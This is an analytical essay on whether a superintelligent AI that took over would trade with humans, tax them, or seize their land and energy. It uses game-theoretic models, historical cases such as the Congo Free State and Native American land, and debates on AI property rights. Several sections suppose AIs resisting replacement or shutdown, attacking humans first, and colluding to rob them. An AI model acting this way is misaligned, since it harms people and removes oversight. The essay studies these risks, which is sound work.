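Whether a stronger party gains more by taking than by trading depends largely on whether it can use the resources without their owners. A thief who steals a farmer's harvest gets it only once, and the farmer may plant less next year, so trade could easily be worth more. But a thief who takes the field, and can farm it just as well, gets every later harvest without paying for any of them. The farmer is then safe only if taking the field would require more effort or risk than it is worth. A superintelligence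 that could replace people would face the same kind of choice about the land and energy that keep them alive.

### Hume's powerless creatures

In "Of Justice", from *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was too weak in body and mind to resist people or retaliate, however badly they treated it. Hume thought people would have a humane duty to treat these creatures gently but would not be bound by justice. He thought the creatures would have no property, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

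Hume reached this conclusion from his view that people keep rules about property only because the rules are useful. The rules would have no purpose if everything were as plentiful as air, and survivors of a shipwreck may ignore them to stay alive. Someone with absolute power over others has no use for the rules either, since the others cannot retaliate. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and connects it with the idea that justice requires a rough equality of power.

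The moral conclusion is hard to accept, since robbing people seems no less wrong when they can't fight back. But as a prediction about an indifferent AI, the passage if anything understates the danger. Hume's creatures could still appeal to human compassion, whereas such an AI would have none. It would hold back only if taking involved too much effort or risk, or if it would lose something that people would otherwise have supplied.

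Economists who study conflict work with the same two considerations. In their models, a group can put its labour and materials into producing goods or into weapons for taking them. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* assumes, for example, that groups negotiate or fight depending on which they expect to bring the larger net benefit. In most of these models both sides can arm themselves, so attacking takes more resources. Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007) points out that when one side can't arm itself, the models predict that the other will plunder it. The paper then looks for ways a permanently weak group could still trade.

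### Punishment and flight

Thompson uses this kind of economics to argue that a misaligned superintelligence might not rob people of everything. The AI in his model wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He studies its choice in four games, each of which removes some protection that people had before. He also assumes that the AI can control any agents it creates, whereas the economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that a paperclip-maker might restrain itself because it could not control them.

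At first people can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it or cutting off its electricity, computing power or internet access. The AI gains most from theft that goes unpunished, less from trade, and least from theft followed by punishment. People will punish it only if they would lose less by doing so than by letting the theft pass. So the AI trades if it expects to be punished for stealing, and steals otherwise. Some minor theft could continue even while people were in charge, just as societies put up with some crime because stopping all of it would take too many resources.

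That protection would disappear once a takeover was complete. Thompson then supposes that several equally powerful AIs each control a territory, and that people can move between territories. An AI can rob people of everything, or it can skim, which means taking little enough that they stay. If it ever robs them of everything, they leave for good. Their threat to leave is believable because a rival AI would take less from them. Thompson suggests that the rival might need less zinc, be more benevolent or be better at stealing.

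People's ability to leave gives the AI a reason to hold back only if it wants something they can take with them. Skilled workers can leave with some of their tools, but not with fields or ore deposits. If the AI wants the land, their leaving gives it what it wants. Those who leave also need a rival to the AI that considers them worth the food and land they use.

### The stationary bandit

People might have nowhere to go if one AI controlled everything or all the AIs worked together. Thompson's argument for this case comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which tries to explain why people in 1920s China often preferred warlords to travelling bandits. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily and kept much of the money, yet most of them seem to have liked his rule far better than the bandits' raids.

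In Olson's account, a roving bandit takes all he can find because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. People who expect this produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves away can collect more by taking only part of what people produce, since they then have a reason to go on working. He also gains from keeping them alive and making them more productive. If he takes a third of all income, he gains by spending on order or roads until the last dollar spent raises total income by only three dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk.

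The stationary bandit still takes as much as he can. He raises taxes until a further increase would discourage so much work that he would collect less, and he spends the money on whatever he likes.

In Thompson's version, the AI chooses each period whether to trade, steal everything or tax. Taxing means taking a share for nothing while leaving people enough to keep producing. The people make no choices, because they can neither punish the AI nor escape. Thompson adds that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more and there would be more to tax. But Olson doubts such promises, because by definition no judge can make an autocrat keep them.

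The AI never chooses fair trade in this game or in the one with rival AIs, because Thompson assumes that taking a share without payment is worth more to it than buying. Humans who survive therefore have part of what they produce taken indefinitely. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient slave-owner would provide food, health care and education if these raised the slaves' output enough, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it. People would stay alive, but few would consider this a good future.

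### How patient the AI would have to be

The same calculation decides whether the AI skims in the game with rivals and whether it taxes in the game without them. Let $S$ be what it gains in the period when it takes everything, and $s$ what it gains in each period afterwards, when people have left or have little reason to work. Let $T$ be what it gets each period from taxing or skimming. (In the inequality about replacement, $T$ stood for the value of a person's work.) Thompson assumes that

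$$S > T > s > E$$

where $E$ is the gain from fair trade.

The AI's patience is measured by its discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a gain one period later is worth compared with the same gain now. Taxing forever is worth

$$T + \delta T + \delta^2 T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-\delta}$$

and taking everything at once is worth

$$S + \delta s + \delta^2 s + \dots = S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

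Taxing is at least as good when

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $T \ge S - \delta S + \delta s$, which rearranges to

$$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T$$

If the AI takes everything, it gets $S - T$ more now but $T - s$ less in every later period, and a patient AI gives those later losses more weight.

Suppose that $S$ is 100, $T$ is 30 and $s$ is 10. The AI taxes only if its discount factor $\delta$ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. If $\delta$ is 0.8, taxing is worth 150 and taking everything is worth 140. If $\delta$ is 0.7, taxing is worth 100 and taking everything is worth about 123.

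Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily. An AI has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. Olson similarly argues that subjects had good reason to wish their king a long life. A ruler who expects to be gone within a year gains by confiscating anything worth more than the tax it would bring in during that year.

A long-lived AI might not value the distant future, since its goals might concern only the next few years. An AI that feared a rival might also take what it could while it still had power.

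A more serious problem is that even a very patient AI would prefer to have resources sooner if it could make them grow. If its industry doubled every year, a tonne of metal now would be worth two tonnes next year, and the AI would act as though its discount factor were 0.5. In the example, it would take everything whenever it could make resources grow by more than about 29 per cent a year. The period just after a takeover, when its industry might be growing fastest, could therefore be the most dangerous. Once growth slowed, the AI would have more reason to tax people, but they might not have survived until then.

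### If the AI can use the land itself

Patience helps only if the AI would get more each period from taxing people than it would after robbing them ($T > s$). Thompson assumes this because people who have lost everything will produce less zinc, and robbery may destroy workers and equipment. That accounts for what people would produce afterwards, but $s$ should also include whatever the AI could produce itself with the mines, land and power stations it had taken.

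With $S$ at 100 and $T$ at 30 as before, the patience needed rises quickly with $s$:

| Gain per period after taking everything ($s$) | Lowest $\delta$ at which taxing is as good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None |

If the AI could earn 60 each period by using what it had seized, taking everything would bring in 100 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while taxing would bring in only 30 each period. Taking everything would leave the AI better off in every period, so it would prefer this however patient it was. By the formula, it would need a discount factor of 1.75 to prefer taxing, which is impossible.

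Thompson defends his assumption with comparative advantage. He argues that a superintelligence might leave zinc mining to people and tax them, because its processing power would be worth more for interstellar engineering or designing tiny machines. This shows at most that human work would be worth something to the AI, which doesn't establish that $T$ is greater than $s$. Simple machines could also mine the zinc instead of people.

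A stronger party has less reason to hold back from taking land than from taking other property. The stationary bandit holds back because people who fear confiscation produce less, but nobody produces land, so confiscating it can't reduce the supply. Kings usually left peasants on the land because they needed people to farm it, but an AI with enough robots would not need them. Solar panels also get so much more energy from land than crops do that people would have to be remarkably productive for taxing their work to yield more than using the same land for machines.

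Olson notes a similar limit on human conquerors. Hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves or subjugate other tribes, because a captive could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape, and the AI is impatient. But the AI doesn't have to be impatient if it has a better use for what people live on. His model also doesn't include the option of killing people. After a robbery in the game without rivals, they stay where they are, and the AI takes whatever they still manage to produce. The model can therefore explain why a ruler might tax people instead of robbing them repeatedly, but not why an AI would spare them if it wanted their land for something else.

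He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing people produce. He thinks it would have little reason to steal. In his view, it might still do a lot of damage, for instance through pollution, but people might be able to pay it to do less. But an AI that didn't need human workers could still want the land people lived on. People would also have to offer it a payment that it couldn't simply take.

### Payment in advance

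Work that people have not yet done is one such payment. In Thompson's last game, the AI has only one chance to take from people, so it has no future taxes to protect. This is perhaps because many AIs have uncertain claims to the same zinc. People move first, and can produce either a surplus to sell or only enough to live on.

If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they don't, robbing them brings in so little that the AI would do better to leave them alone. But it can also pay them first and collect the zinc later. Let $E$ be the gain from trade, $I$ the gain from ignoring people and using its efforts elsewhere, and $\beta$ the AI's discount factor over the wait. Paying in advance is at least as good as ignoring people when $\beta E \ge I$, or

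$$\beta \ge \frac{I}{E}$$

If trade were worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people were worth 40, the AI would trade with people whenever $\beta$ was at least 0.8. A less patient AI, with a lower $\beta$, would leave people to live on what they produced for themselves. People would keep their side of the bargain because otherwise the AI would come back and take what little they had.

Thompson presents this as his bleakest case, yet a patient AI pays people properly here, which it never does when it can skim or tax them. The result depends on the AI being unable to force people to work, even though Thompson discusses slavery elsewhere in the paper. It also depends on the AI's worst option being to rob people who produce only enough to live on. Producing little would not protect people from an AI that wanted their land, since it could take the land regardless of their output.

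### African villages and armed caravans

Thompson based this game on Leeson's study of west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of about 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export from the Angolan coast. The villages that supplied these goods were mostly unfortified and had few guns, which they could get only from the caravans. A caravan could rob a village and escape to the coast, while the villagers had to stay where they were.

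Leeson attributes the trade that still took place to credit. Villagers kept few valuable goods in stock and left the rubber in the forest until somebody had paid for it. Traders handed over cloth, alcohol or tobacco, which the villagers soon used up, so the traders had little to take back. The traders then waited, sometimes for years, for delivery. A trader who was owed ivory also wanted his debtors to stay alive, and had a reason to protect them from other caravans. By the end of the century, exports of this kind from Angola alone came to nearly $4 million a year.

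Villages whose wealth was mostly livestock and slaves could not protect themselves in this way, because they always had something worth stealing. Leeson thinks this is one reason chiefs demanded tribute before letting a caravan trade. If plundering a village was worth $W$ to a caravan and trade on credit was worth $\delta E$, the caravan would pay up to $\delta E - W$ for permission to trade. Impatient caravans still attacked, but the tribute from patient ones helped cover the losses from these attacks.

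The caravans wanted villagers' work, because finding elephants and gathering rubber took time and local knowledge. They were always on the move, so they had no use for the land. But some of them wanted slaves, and villages could not protect people as they protected goods, by leaving them uncollected in the forest. Leeson found that credit seldom appears in records from the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important export, and often appears in those from the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had largely replaced them. This fits his theory, but his main sources are about 20 European travellers from the later period, so part of the difference may reflect gaps in the earlier records.

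The strategy failed to the north, in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled from 1885 to 1908. His officials wanted the same wild rubber, but they had soldiers and permanent posts, so they did not need to offer credit. They took hostages, and their soldiers killed villagers who failed to bring in enough. Withholding work protected villagers from traders who had to move on, but not from a government that could stay and force them to produce. A superintelligence that had taken over would be in a position much more like Leopold's than the traders'.

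### Native American land

Hume thought that the "great superiority" of Europeans had led them to see Native Americans as people see animals, and to abandon justice and even humane treatment in dealing with them. But for a long time Native nations could resist effectively, and Europeans often found it cheaper to bargain with them than to fight.

Whether the newcomers traded or took also depended partly on what they wanted. Fur traders depended on Native hunters, and the Independent Institute notes that the English found this trade profitable and war costly. Farmers who came to settle wanted the land itself. The Montana Historical Society describes how the fur trade came first in Montana, followed by settlers passing through and then settlers who stayed. Over the same period, hunters nearly wiped out the bison that had fed the Plains peoples for thousands of years.

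The historian Patrick Wolfe contrasts this with slavery in *The Pinky Show's What is settler colonialism?* Slaveholders wanted people's labour and went to some trouble to keep them alive, whereas settlers valued Indigenous people only for the land they could take from them. Yudkowsky uses the same history against the argument from comparative advantage: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

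Even so, the United States bought a great deal of land before it turned mainly to war. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994) explain the change by the costs and benefits of fighting. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of their article dates the change to about 1830, when frequent treaties and few battles gave way to more warfare as the frontier moved west. At first, settlers who wanted land often had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. A standing army shifted most of that burden to other people, as Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* explains.

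The army probably made a difference, but the dates match only roughly. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and The American Conservative puts its rise after the Civil War, both later than 1830. The American Conservative also points out that the Plains peoples moved with the bison, which made it harder for them to enforce claims to particular land and harder for settlers to buy it.

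The number of treaties is also poor evidence of how freely people sold. *The elasticity of force (Wood, 1992)* concludes that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid. Some sellers had no authority to sell. A minority faction of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota in 1835 without the consent of the Cherokee government. The army then used the treaty to justify driving the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

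*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models this pressure. Settlers choose how much violence to use, and an Indigenous people chooses how much to resist. The settlers then offer a price for the land, and war follows if the people refuse it. The settlers use violence first because it lets them offer less. The paper counts attacks, threats, and settlement that spread disease and drove away game as violence. *The dark side of efficiency* (Kades, 2000) treats such settlement as part of a strategy to get the land as cheaply as possible.

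As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a people values its land at 100, has a 40 per cent chance of keeping it in a war, and would suffer losses of 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 30 to them, so they would accept any offer above 30. If the settlers first weaken them until their chance is 20 per cent, an offer just above 10 is enough. If they have no chance of keeping the land, they do better to leave without payment than to fight.

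By the twentieth century the United States had paid about $800 million for Native land, according to the Independent Institute. That averages about 42 cents an acre over the 1.9 billion acres of the contiguous states, though the government took some of this land without paying. From 1820 it usually resold land to settlers for at least $1.25 an acre. Taking land by force also meant losing soldiers. Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, counts more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes involving the army by the end of the nineteenth century, with over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing.

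These costs help explain why the government paid anything at all. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also find that outside supporters can raise the price and reduce the violence by making resistance easier. After a takeover, people would need such support from another powerful party, since their own resistance would do a superintelligence almost no harm.

What the stronger party wanted, and whether it could use force to get it, goes a long way towards explaining how each case turned out:

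| Stronger party | What it wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fur traders in North America | Native hunters' work | Mostly trade |
| Caravans seeking ivory, rubber and wax | Villagers' work | Trade on credit, with some plunder |
| Caravans seeking slaves | The people themselves | Capture |
| Congo Free State | Villagers' work | Forced labour and killing |
| Settlers in North America | Land | Cheap purchase, war and removal |

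A stronger party that needed people's work had a reason to keep at least some of them alive, but it traded with them only where force would not get the work done more cheaply. A handful of cases can't establish a general law, and the people in them differed in many other ways. In every case, the stronger party also still needed human labour. Settlers who took land had to farm it themselves or find others to do it, and many used enslaved Africans. A superintelligence with enough robots could take the land without needing people to work it.

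## Whether law and property rights would protect humans

A superintelligence that ruled alone would have no need of law. If many AIs shared the world, they would need some way to stop robbing one another, and several writers argue that whatever protected the AIs would protect humans too:

1. Many AIs with different goals will share power, and none will be able to overpower all the rest.
2. They will need secure property in order to trade and invest.
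3. The rules they inherit will be human ones, under which people own a great deal.
4. An AI that robs people weakens the rules that protect its own property.
5. So AIs will leave people and their property alone.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared future humans to retirees, who have few skills to sell and mostly need other people to respect their savings. The argument requires AIs to need one another, but not to like humans or want their labour.

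### Getting rich within the law

Barnett expects people to live on what they own if their wages collapse. He argues that AIs could become vastly richer than people by selling their work honestly, without the risks of a war. As people grew weaker, killing them would become easier, but there would also be less reason to do it. Jeff Bezos does not rob minimum-wage workers to protect his position, because they don't threaten it.

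Barnett adds that stealing from people would damage a system AIs rely on. Countries with good institutions don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. AIs could also become "old" when newer models make them obsolete, and would then want the same protection.

Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AIs with legal freedoms could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips could take a job and use its wages to buy them.

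A rich AI might not see people as a threat, but it could still want their land, as American settlers wanted Native land. Even if it had earned its fortune lawfully, it could add to it by taking farmland from people who could not stop it.

### Why each side might attack first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein work out a version of the argument in detail. They begin with current law, under which an AI is its maker's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can foresee this and has good reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would not help much, because it already expects to be shut down.

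They model the conflict as a game played once. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently disempowering or destroying humans. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

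If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had ignored each other.

A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because if either side broke it there might be no court left to enforce it. Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help, but whatever the AI gained, humans would lose. In one version, an AI with this right gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying an owner who exploits it, more than the 1,000 it would get from war. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans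 with less than 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone.

### Trading in small steps

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, which treats the relationship as a game, each trade earns each side only 3 points, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack.

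Peace is still not the only stable outcome. A side that expects an attack does better to attack as well, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Let $V$ be the total value of continued trade to one side, and $q$ the chance that the other side will keep the peace. Trading is better than attacking when

$$qV > 5000q + 1000(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{1000}{V-4000}$$

Each side has to be 99.9 per cent sure of the other if $V$ is 5,001, but only 17 per cent sure if $V$ is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous, to show that humans intend to trade.

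Their basic calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same weight as one today. They say discounting later gains would generally just require more trades, but if an AI discounts heavily enough, no number of trades is sufficient. With a discount factor of $\delta$ per trade, trading forever is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. At one trade a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year from now at more than about 80 per cent of the same gain today. An AI whose industry doubled every year would value next year's gain at 50 per cent, and trading forever would be worth only about 1,600 points to it, unless the gains from trade also grew.

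The fixed prize of 5,000 is a bigger problem, because land and power stations go on producing after someone has seized them. If the seized property earned the AI more than 3 points in the time each trade takes, attacking would be better no matter how long the trading could have lasted. Thompson's model of taxation had the same weakness.

### When humans have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing an AI wants to buy. People could sell land and computers until they ran out, but then they would have to sell their work.

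Salib argued from comparative advantage in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He imagined an AI with the goal of finding prime numbers but too few chips. It would pay people to sweep around its servers instead of using its chips to control a cleaning robot. Filan objected that wages might be too low to live on, and that explaining a job to a human might take the AI more resources than doing the job. Salib agreed that either could happen.

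The paper also grants, as Smith did, that the argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because it would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might end the shortage, for instance by developing fusion, and then be limited by chips. But chip factories also need land and energy, and an AI that could build plenty of cheap robots would not need human cleaners.

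For trade to keep the peace, it must also have no foreseeable end. If both sides knew that human work would be worthless to AIs in ten years, humans would want to attack before then, the AIs would want to attack before the humans did, and so on back to the present. Filan asked whether it would then be better not to find out how long human work would stay valuable. Salib thought that, on average, people should learn more, because knowing what is coming could help them shape it. He also hoped that, in return for their rights, AIs might accept legal limits on how fast they improved.

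Salib and Goldstein apply their proposal to AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating humans but would run a real risk in trying. If the first AIs considered for rights could easily defeat humanity and needed nothing from it, they write, "We are dead either way." A superintelligence might still count as moderately powerful if it stood to lose a lot in a war. But after a takeover it would have little to fear from humans, so Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights is mainly about preventing a takeover.

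### Whether AIs would fear being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that people would live on rent and dividends even if no one needed their labour, and that AIs would leave them alone because robbing them would make every owner less secure. Assadi works at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers and also employs Barnett.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which is about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could change the constitution to allow it, and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took over industry and seized grain from peasants. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

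The Russian case is weaker evidence than it looks. Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. Humans who lived on dividends would be more like absentee landlords. After the Second World War, Japan's government forced such landlords to sell their land for sums that inflation had made almost worthless, and passed the land on to tenant farmers. Other Japanese kept investing, and the economy grew very fast. Governments can sometimes take property from one clearly defined group without frightening everyone else, although the Japanese landlords were not killed.

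In a later interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Filan suggested that AIs could draw an obvious line by taking property only from those who did nothing useful. Assadi answered that any AI might become useless one day while still owning what it had earned. A rule that the useless lose everything would be bad for anyone who planned to retire, so weaker AIs would have reason to oppose it.

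Assadi asks why people couldn't upgrade themselves to avoid becoming obsolete if AIs can. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can inspect every part of them. Assadi replies that uploaded human minds would have the same advantage. But an AI may not need to stay useful itself. If its goal is to make paperclips, it can leave its savings to a newer model with the same goal, provided it can build one it trusts. A rule against agents that are no longer useful would then be much less of a threat to it.

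AIs that feared the rule would also need enough power to block it. In the American South before the Civil War, slaveholders borrowed, traded and sued one another under a detailed law of property that let enslaved people own nothing. Free Black people had good reason to fear being next, and kidnappers sold some of them into slavery, but they could not change the law. The slaveholders, who made the law, kept their own property secure under it for generations.

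### A rule that leaves humans out

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he will rob his neighbours, and other AIs might likewise still trust an AI that took things from people.

One reply is that hens have never owned property, whereas people own shares, land and debts that AIs would already be dealing with. So it matters whether AIs could agree on a rule that excludes humans as easily as on one that includes them. It would be clear enough whom the rule excluded, since it is usually easy to tell a human from a program. Uploads, and companies that people and AIs own jointly, would be harder cases, but the AIs could settle them one by one.

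AIs would find it harder to agree on a new rule than to state one. They could follow the existing law without negotiating, because it would already be in force. A new rule would help some AIs but hurt those that sell to people or have lent them money. The AIs would also have to divide what they took from people, and might fight over it.

Suppose people own a share $h$ of all wealth, and the AIs divide it in proportion to what each already has. If all goes well, each AI's wealth is multiplied by $1/(1-h)$. But there is some chance $r$ that the change destroys trust among the AIs and costs each of them a fraction $L$ of its wealth. On average, the AIs gain when

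$$\frac{1-rL}{1-h} > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad h > rL$$

If a breakdown would cost the AIs half their wealth and people own 1 per cent of everything, a breakdown risk of just over 2 per cent is enough to protect people. If people own 20 per cent, the risk has to be over 40 per cent. The fear of a breakdown therefore protects people best when they own little, as Barnett's argument suggests. But people would still own nearly everything when AIs first became able to run the economy.

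The risk also depends on how well AIs can check one another's intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them all. Humans could not take part because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. If AIs could verify that they all meant to rob only humans, $r$ would be close to zero and even a small $h$ would be worth taking.

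Assadi doubts that verification would work so well. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party to a jointly built AI could hide a back door in it. As long as AIs have to judge one another by past behaviour, he argues, stealing will make them look less reliable. He may be right about early AIs, whose workings are hard to read. But they would only need to reduce distrust enough to make one agreement that would benefit nearly all of them. Later AIs could also be designed to make verification easier.

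Human law also works partly because most people don't steal even when they could get away with it. AIs might lack such scruples. AIs without them, including any that served as police and judges, would steal whenever they could gain from it without being caught, so they would have to watch one another closely. People would be the easiest victims because they would be the least able to notice a theft or prove who committed it.

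### A city owned by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. Nobody could predict exactly when or how this arrangement would end, but the humans would very likely soon hold nearly all the power.

The example is a little unfair to people, who can understand a contract and complain when someone breaks it, but it does show a weakness in their position. They would own most of the world on paper while AIs did the work, kept the records and controlled the machines. Infants can own fortunes because courts run by adults will punish a trustee who robs them. If AIs ran the courts, people would depend on judges who would gain from ruling against them.

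Owners who lose power sometimes keep part of their wealth. In 1760 King George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed yearly payment from Parliament, and his successors still live in palaces. But many of his subjects wanted to keep a king, and nobody needed the palaces for anything vital. An AI that was indifferent to humans and had a use for their farmland would have neither reason to let them keep it.

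Assadi's view has some historical support in cases where the stronger party moved in gradually. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948. His clearest example of a stronger party profiting by taking everything is Tasmania. Rising seas had cut its people off from the mainland for about 12,000 years before British settlers arrived. The settlers killed many of them in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi concludes that people would be safer if AIs joined human society slowly, in many varieties, than if a powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly. He also accepts that a single AI able to defeat everyone would have no practical reason not to steal everything. In January 2026 he estimated only a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AIs would improve themselves fast enough to produce a sudden leap.

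### What a negotiated settlement would leave people

Even without shared laws, both sides could gain by agreeing on a war's likely result instead of fighting, because war is wasteful. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about human wars in 1995. He argued that rational parties may still fight because they have private information, cannot trust each other's promises, or cannot divide what they are fighting over. Barnett thinks these obstacles need not prevent a settlement between people and AIs.

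Salib and Goldstein give an example in which each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so any split that gives both sides more than that is better for both. More generally, if the AI wins with probability $w$ and war destroys a fraction $d$, humans should accept anything above $(1-w)(1-d)$, and the AI will leave them at most $1-w(1-d)$. The range shrinks as the AI gets stronger:

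| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Least humans should accept | Most the AI would leave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 100% | 0.0001% | 0 | 0.0001% |

The AI could limit its offer to slightly more than the minimum humans should accept, as settlers did when buying Native American land. In the last row, that minimum is nothing.

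Whether people could live on their share depends on what the two sides are dividing. Cropland covers about a tenth of the world's land, so 2 per cent of the land would not feed everyone at present yields. But a millionth of the Sun's output is over 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Barnett describes a future in which people own 0.01 per cent of the universe and are still far richer than they are now. To reach that future, they would have to survive the period when the AI was still building on Earth and their needs took up a large part of its resources.

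They would also need the AI to keep its word as it grew stronger. An AI that had agreed to leave people 19 per cent could demand a new deal once it was sure of winning, and each new deal would still be better for both sides than war. Critics of Barnett extend this reasoning to argue that if the AI would lose almost nothing by killing everyone, the only bargain left might be a painless death for people who agreed not to resist.

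Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked, which might hurt AIs far more than people. This could deter an AI that still depended on a few vulnerable factories, but it would be much less useful against one that had found and disabled the system or had built factories that people could not reach.

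## Whether humans would be kept as pets

Pets can't own property or enforce a contract, yet many of them live long and comfortable lives because somebody loves them. If a superintelligence felt the same way about people, it might look after them even though they could neither pay for their keep nor defend themselves. This hope depends on three premises:

1. The AI would feel affection for people, or something with the same effect.
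2. Existing people would satisfy that feeling better than anything else the AI could find or make.
3. The life it gave them would be good enough to count as being spared.

Most people who use the comparison defend only the first premise, and several of the best-known remarks about it were warnings.

### Where the comparison comes from

In 1863 Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would rule the Earth and that man would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off, since people treat their own animals kindly. But he expected kindness because machines needed people to build, feed and repair them, and he noted that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be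 destroyed immediately. A passage on the same theme in his 1872 novel *Erewhon* calls the fate of the horse and dog "so dishonourable a future" and complains that many people seem ready to accept it.

The most famous version comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article, Darrach (1970) discusses what might happen if a computer in charge of the economy or nuclear defences put efficiency above ethics. Minsky said that people would then survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and added: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach is not an entirely reliable source. He calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him about how soon human-level machines would arrive.

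Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, seems more cheerful about the idea in a popular quotation. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* quotes him as looking ahead to a time when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and adding that he is rooting for the machines. In Liversidge's interview, *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987), the two remarks answer different questions. Shannon said he was rooting for machines when Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers depressed him. He mentioned dogs later, after saying that he could easily imagine being friends with a robot. The interview is a reprint that differs slightly from the original in Omni magazine, so its editors may have joined the two remarks. They already appeared together in an email that Fehlinger (2001) forwarded in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*.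 According to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, he doubted that machines would take over.

In December 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told South Korea's president that superintelligences would be 10,000 times smarter than people, who would be like fish beside them. He meant the comparison to be reassuring. As The Jakarta Post reported in *SoftBank's Son says super AI could make humans win Nobel Prize* (2025), he said that people try to make their pets happy, and that a superintelligence would have no need to eat us because it "does not eat protein". But the usual fear is that an AI would want people's land and sunlight.

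### What keeps different animals alive

Several kinds of animal survive alongside people, for different reasons:

| Relation | Example | Why people let it live | What could end this |
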